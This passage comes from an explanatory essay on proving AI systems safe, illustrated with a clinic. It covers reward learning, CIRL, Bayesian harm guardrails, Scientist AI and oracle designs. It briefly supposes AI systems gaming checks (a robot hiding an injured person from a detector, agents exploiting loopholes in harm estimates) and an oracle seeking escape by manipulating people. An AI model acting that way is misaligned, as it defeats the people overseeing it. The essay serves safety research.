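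The clinic's proof is about g, a learned stand-in for dangerous rashes. To apply the proof to real rashes, the clinic also needs a statistical estimate of how often g is wrong. If g recognises all 300 test photos of dangerous rashes, the clinic can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such photos, as long as the test photos resemble the ones parents send.

Distilling a network into code loses much of its advantage when the specification contains another network, g. The proof has to cover every photo for which g outputs "dangerous", which requires analysing g's weights. The clinic can avoid this analysis by having the program call g and return the hospital message whenever the output is "dangerous", but then the proof is trivial and the program still depends on g being right.

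Better tools can help when a neural network remains inside an otherwise ordinary program. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a language in which engineers write one specification for the network. The tool uses that specification to train and verify the network, then exports the result to a proof assistant, where engineers can use it in a proof about the rest of the program. They still have to state what they want in the specification.

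*Neuro-Symbolic Verification* suggests using another specification network to recognise realistic inputs, so that a verifier doesn't reject a program for failing on random noise. This makes the theorem more relevant but weaker. If a parent's new phone takes photos that the network classifies as unrealistic, the theorem doesn't cover those photos.

Errors in a specification network, like those in a world model, are more dangerous when a system plans actions that exploit them. A household robot that must avoid situations in which a network outputs "injured" could satisfy the rule by covering an injured person with a blanket, another example of Goodhart's law.

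### Learning what people want from what they do

A machine could try to learn the whole objective instead of the meaning of single words. Reward learning assumes that a reward function R(s, a, s′) describes what people want. The function gives a number to each step, in which someone takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer these numbers from an expert's decisions.

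Many reward functions usually fit the same decisions. A function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every decision equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell partly described this ambiguity in 2000. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out its exact extent for several kinds of data. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂.

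Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation, and let γ, which is less than 1, be the factor by which each later step counts for less. Define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting situation. Every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best plans stay the same.

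The ambiguity matters when the world changes. Suppose a doctor sees many children with a mild virus. If she sends them home, 90% recover and 10% get worse. Sending a child to hospital has a reward of −1, and these three reward functions disagree about what happens at home:

| Reward function | Child recovers at home | Child gets worse at home | Average if 10% get worse | Average if 50% get worse |
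|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perverse | −1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

While 10% of the children get worse, sending them home is the better choice under all three functions, because 0 is better than −1. A machine could therefore watch the doctor forever without learning which function she has in mind. If the virus mutates and half the children get worse, hospital becomes the better choice under the intended function, but home is still better under the other two.

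Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of data sources, including an expert's decisions. When a reward function is learned in one environment and used in another, it can give any average reward to an action whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards that depend on what happens next, as they do in the table.

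Designers could make a learning method favor the intended function, for example by building in the assumption that illness is bad, but they would then be writing part of the specification themselves.

People can also compare outcomes directly, which tells a machine more than watching them decide. Anyone can say that a child recovering is better than a child getting worse, and this rules out the indifferent and perverse functions. Researchers often assume that people choose the better of two outcomes, A and B, with a probability of

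1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much better it is and β measures how reliable people are. If β = 1, people choose correctly 73% of the time when d = 1 and 95% of the time when d = 3, so their mistakes reveal how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind between all possible sequences of events, long or short, determine the reward of every possible step.

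People who never make mistakes reveal less about how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose they always rank recovering at home above a night in hospital, and a night in hospital above death. These rankings fit a reward of −2 for death as well as −1,000,000, so a machine can't learn from them how large a risk of death would justify a night in hospital. Real people almost never make mistakes when comparing the outcomes that matter most. If death is 20 points worse than a night in hospital, the formula predicts about two mistakes per billion comparisons, far too few to measure.

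Combining several kinds of data reduces the ambiguity, especially when the data come from different environments. But Skalse and colleagues assume that the learning method has an exactly correct model of how people behave, and they acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit such a model perfectly. If a tired doctor sends more children home at the end of her shift, the machine may infer that she cares less about children in the evening. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the learned reward function is usually unreadable, and conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can reliably supply specifications.

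A learned reward function is also a stand-in for safety, so proving that a program earns a high reward doesn't prove that the program is safe. Distilling a model into a program doesn't make the reward function easier to read, although researchers could try to distil that too.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the interaction between a person and an AI system as a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The AI system therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and the person has a reason to teach it.

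Suppose the clinic's assistant is considering moving a child's appointment to tomorrow. It estimates a 60% chance that the change would suit the parents, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that it would cause them serious trouble, which costs 20. Phoning them first costs 1 point. The expected rewards are:

- Move the appointment: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Do nothing: 0.
- Ask, and move it only if they agree: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

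Asking is best here, but if the assistant were 99% sure, moving the appointment without asking would earn 9.7 and asking only 8.9. With these numbers, it stops asking once it is more than 95% sure.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that an AI system in such a game is beneficial to the person. A simple version is easy to prove. Since doing nothing is always an option, a system that plays optimally will do at least as well on average as one that does nothing.

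The system takes this average over the goals it considers possible, weighting each by how likely it thinks that goal is. If it is 99% sure that earlier appointments suit parents, but they actually suit only 60% of parents, it will move appointments without asking, and parents will lose an average of 2 points each time. The example also assumes that parents answer correctly. If their answers were no better than coin tosses, asking would have the same expected reward as acting without asking, −2.

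A CIRL theorem can therefore be a proof of benefit within the game, but it needs a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many of the problems of reward learning apply here too. Distilled code would make it easier to prove that the assistant always asks when its estimate is below 95%, but someone would have to check the estimate separately.

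### Bounding harm across many theories

Several reward functions or definitions of harm may remain plausible given all the available data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping all of them and blocking any action that looks too dangerous under any of them.

They call each possibility a theory. A theory gives probabilities for the data and also for harm, a yes-or-no event H, if the agent takes a particular action. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive:

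P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data).

The result is the theory's posterior probability. To find the plausible theories, we list them from the highest posterior to the lowest. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The main theorem is:

if α < δ × P(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest one that any plausible theory gives.

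Here, P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory. The theorem holds at every moment and for every action, and the data don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. But the theorem requires exact posteriors and a list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior above zero.

The proof works because data tend to favour the theory that produced them. If p is the posterior of the true theory, 1/p never rises on average. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ, just as a gambler who plays fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, p always stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than α. Since the posteriors add up to 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, and the highest estimate of harm among the plausible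 theories is at least as high as the true one.

Suppose an unfamiliar illness is spreading, and the clinic starts with four equally likely theories about it. After some weeks of data, they look like this:

| Theory about the illness | Posterior | Chance of harm if the advice is "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| A cold virus | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| A flu virus | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| A bacterial infection | 0.12 | 0.2 |
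| A form of meningitis | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 5%. With α = 0.1, the bacterial infection is plausible, because 0.12 is more than 0.1 × 0.97, but meningitis isn't, because 0.03 is less than 0.1 × 1. The bound is therefore 20%. With α = 0.02, meningitis is plausible too, and the bound rises to 90%. If the clinic blocks advice with a risk above 10%, it would allow "wait" using the average and block it using either bound.

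Since each prior is 0.25, α = 0.1 gives just under 60% confidence in the bound, and α = 0.02 gives just under 92%. For 99% confidence with a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in a hundred million. A single theory with a posterior that small could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data. It uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm, which is meningitis in this example. This bound holds after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't determine how many.

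### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories of how the machine pays. The agent gradually learns the list from its winnings, which include random noise. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The setup imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety.

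The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail and setting. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a lever and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little money. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories. The simpler bound was also very cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false.

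A guardrail with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when the permitted risk was low. When the permitted risk was 10% per turn, even this guardrail allowed many, because that risk over 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The theorem is little help in choosing α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above about 0.001. The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but with large values of α the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its overestimates were mostly for safer levers.

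In this experiment, harm had an exact definition and the agent could calculate the probability of harm under each theory. Bengio and colleagues require a process that produces data about harm rather than a written definition, and they leave the design of that process to future work.

Such data can mislead even a perfect learner. Suppose one theory predicts harm to children and another predicts which harms the hospital will record. As long as the records are complete, the data can't distinguish the two theories. If a child dies at home and nobody tells the hospital, the data favour the wrong theory. A small enough α keeps both theories plausible until the records first miss a harm. If the right theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to prevent the first case of tampering.

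The theorem holds for exact posteriors, which nobody can calculate for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, so a working guardrail would compare a statistical estimate with its threshold. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate. The theorem applies equally to an agent made of readable code and one made of weights, so distilling the agent into code doesn't improve the bound. Verifying the code around the guardrail would still be useful, because it could prove that the agent can't act without going through the guardrail.

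### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it and expects it to serve as a guardrail for AI agents, among other uses. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

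*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the central component. A network learns to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. In its training data, most sentences become records of who said what, such as "a blogger wrote that antibiotics cure colds". This is meant to make the network predict whether antibiotics cure colds instead of repeating what people say. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions.

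Designers can state harm in ordinary language too, and the network can allow for several interpretations of their words. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. With α = 0.5, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% gives a difference of about 0.69, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 30% to 40% gives 0.44 and passes, although it adds a hundred times as much risk.

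The rule also treats withholding an answer as safe, which is wrong when a child has meningitis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis. The rule also limits the effect of each answer but not the total effect of many. If a hundred answers each raised the logit of the probability of harm by 0.04 and the effects added up, that probability would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

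They leave the choice of the harmful event to the designers, and write that choosing one that withstands optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that the choice doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But the guardrail, which blocks harmful answers, won't block a harm that the designers' description leaves out.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than a permitted amount of risk even behind the guardrail. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then:

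the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless. The proof only adds up the groups, so it needs a separate argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues think that R is tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward causing harm.

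They illustrate R with a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 risky turns with each. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given turn, and the errors were independent, a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would misjudge all 10,000 turns. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only an illustration. A predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation might misjudge thousands of turns for the same reason, so the true share could be far larger.

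Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain too little about a new illness, even the ideal posterior may underestimate the danger. The theorem therefore covers little of the clinic's main worry, which is ordinary bad medical advice.

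A predictor can also be inconsistent. If meningitis has a probability of 1% and waiting causes harm in 50% of those cases and 0.1% of others, the total is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6%.

A predictor that outputs 0.1% when queried directly would let through advice that the calculation might block. Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current language models avoid them without special training, and cites earlier work in which models' probabilities broke even simpler rules.

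The theorem supports a more cautious claim than the one on LawZero's website, which says Scientist AI offers "strong safety guarantees". It proves what follows if training has certain properties, and nobody has estimated its constants, so it doesn't yet provide a safety proof or a statistical estimate for any actual system. Distilled code has a supporting role in this design. Bengio and colleagues put any ability to act into ordinary code around the predictor, and engineers could verify that code even though the predictor remains a network.

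### Conditions stricter than safety

A condition can be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Keeping a car in a locked garage stops it from hitting pedestrians, but so does driving it carefully. Sufficient conditions are attractive because some are much easier to state than safety itself.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies this idea to an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper pessimistically assumes that the oracle's goal is to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. One of its designs limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. The clinic's twenty prepared replies would work the same way.

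Distilled code keeps its full advantage for this condition, because a prover can check that every path through the program ends in one of the twenty replies, which is a complete proof of an input–output property. The proof rules out the program composing a message that manipulates parents, but the program could still choose "Stay at home" for a child with meningitis. The list protects against manipulation better than against mistakes, because the same reply can be safe for one family and fatal for another.

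Designers could also limit side effects. For example, they could require that

the difference between what happens after the system acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing ≤ ε.

Limiting a system's effects requires a world model and a way to measure differences between outcomes. If the measure counts every moved air molecule, the system can't speak. If it counts only people's health, a strict limit forbids curing a child as well as poisoning one. The designers could exempt the effects they want, but then they would have to list them. Counting only changes for the worse again requires a definition of harm, with doing nothing as the default.

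Dalrymple and colleagues mention an even stricter idea, that an AI system should have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn about it. This could remove a reason to manipulate people, but the system could still hurt them by accident. A proof about the system's outputs alone wouldn't establish that it has no such incentive, because the incentive concerns why it chooses those outputs. Readable code might show whether a program predicts people's reactions before choosing a reply.

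*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that blocking every forbidden text can require blocking some permitted ones. The paper considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a guard, itself a program, that blocks some of those texts. The guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Otherwise, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

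Suppose the clinic forbids its coding assistant to write any program that would ever delete a patient's records. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever do this, for the same reason that none can tell whether every program stops. A guard could allow only programs without a delete command, but it would wrongly block infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, engineers could in principle list those programs as exceptions, and the guard and the list together would then decide the question for every program.

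The theorem applies even when people have defined the forbidden texts perfectly, so it poses a difficulty beyond that of defining harm. But it doesn't show how often a guard will make mistakes on the texts people request. It also doesn't apply in the same way if texts have a maximum length, because a finite table could then list every forbidden text, although the table might be far too large to build.

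The paper warns that a guardrail can create risks by what it blocks. If the clinic blocks every reply that mentions a rash because some might be wrong, it will also block the one that tells a parent to take a child with meningitis to hospital.
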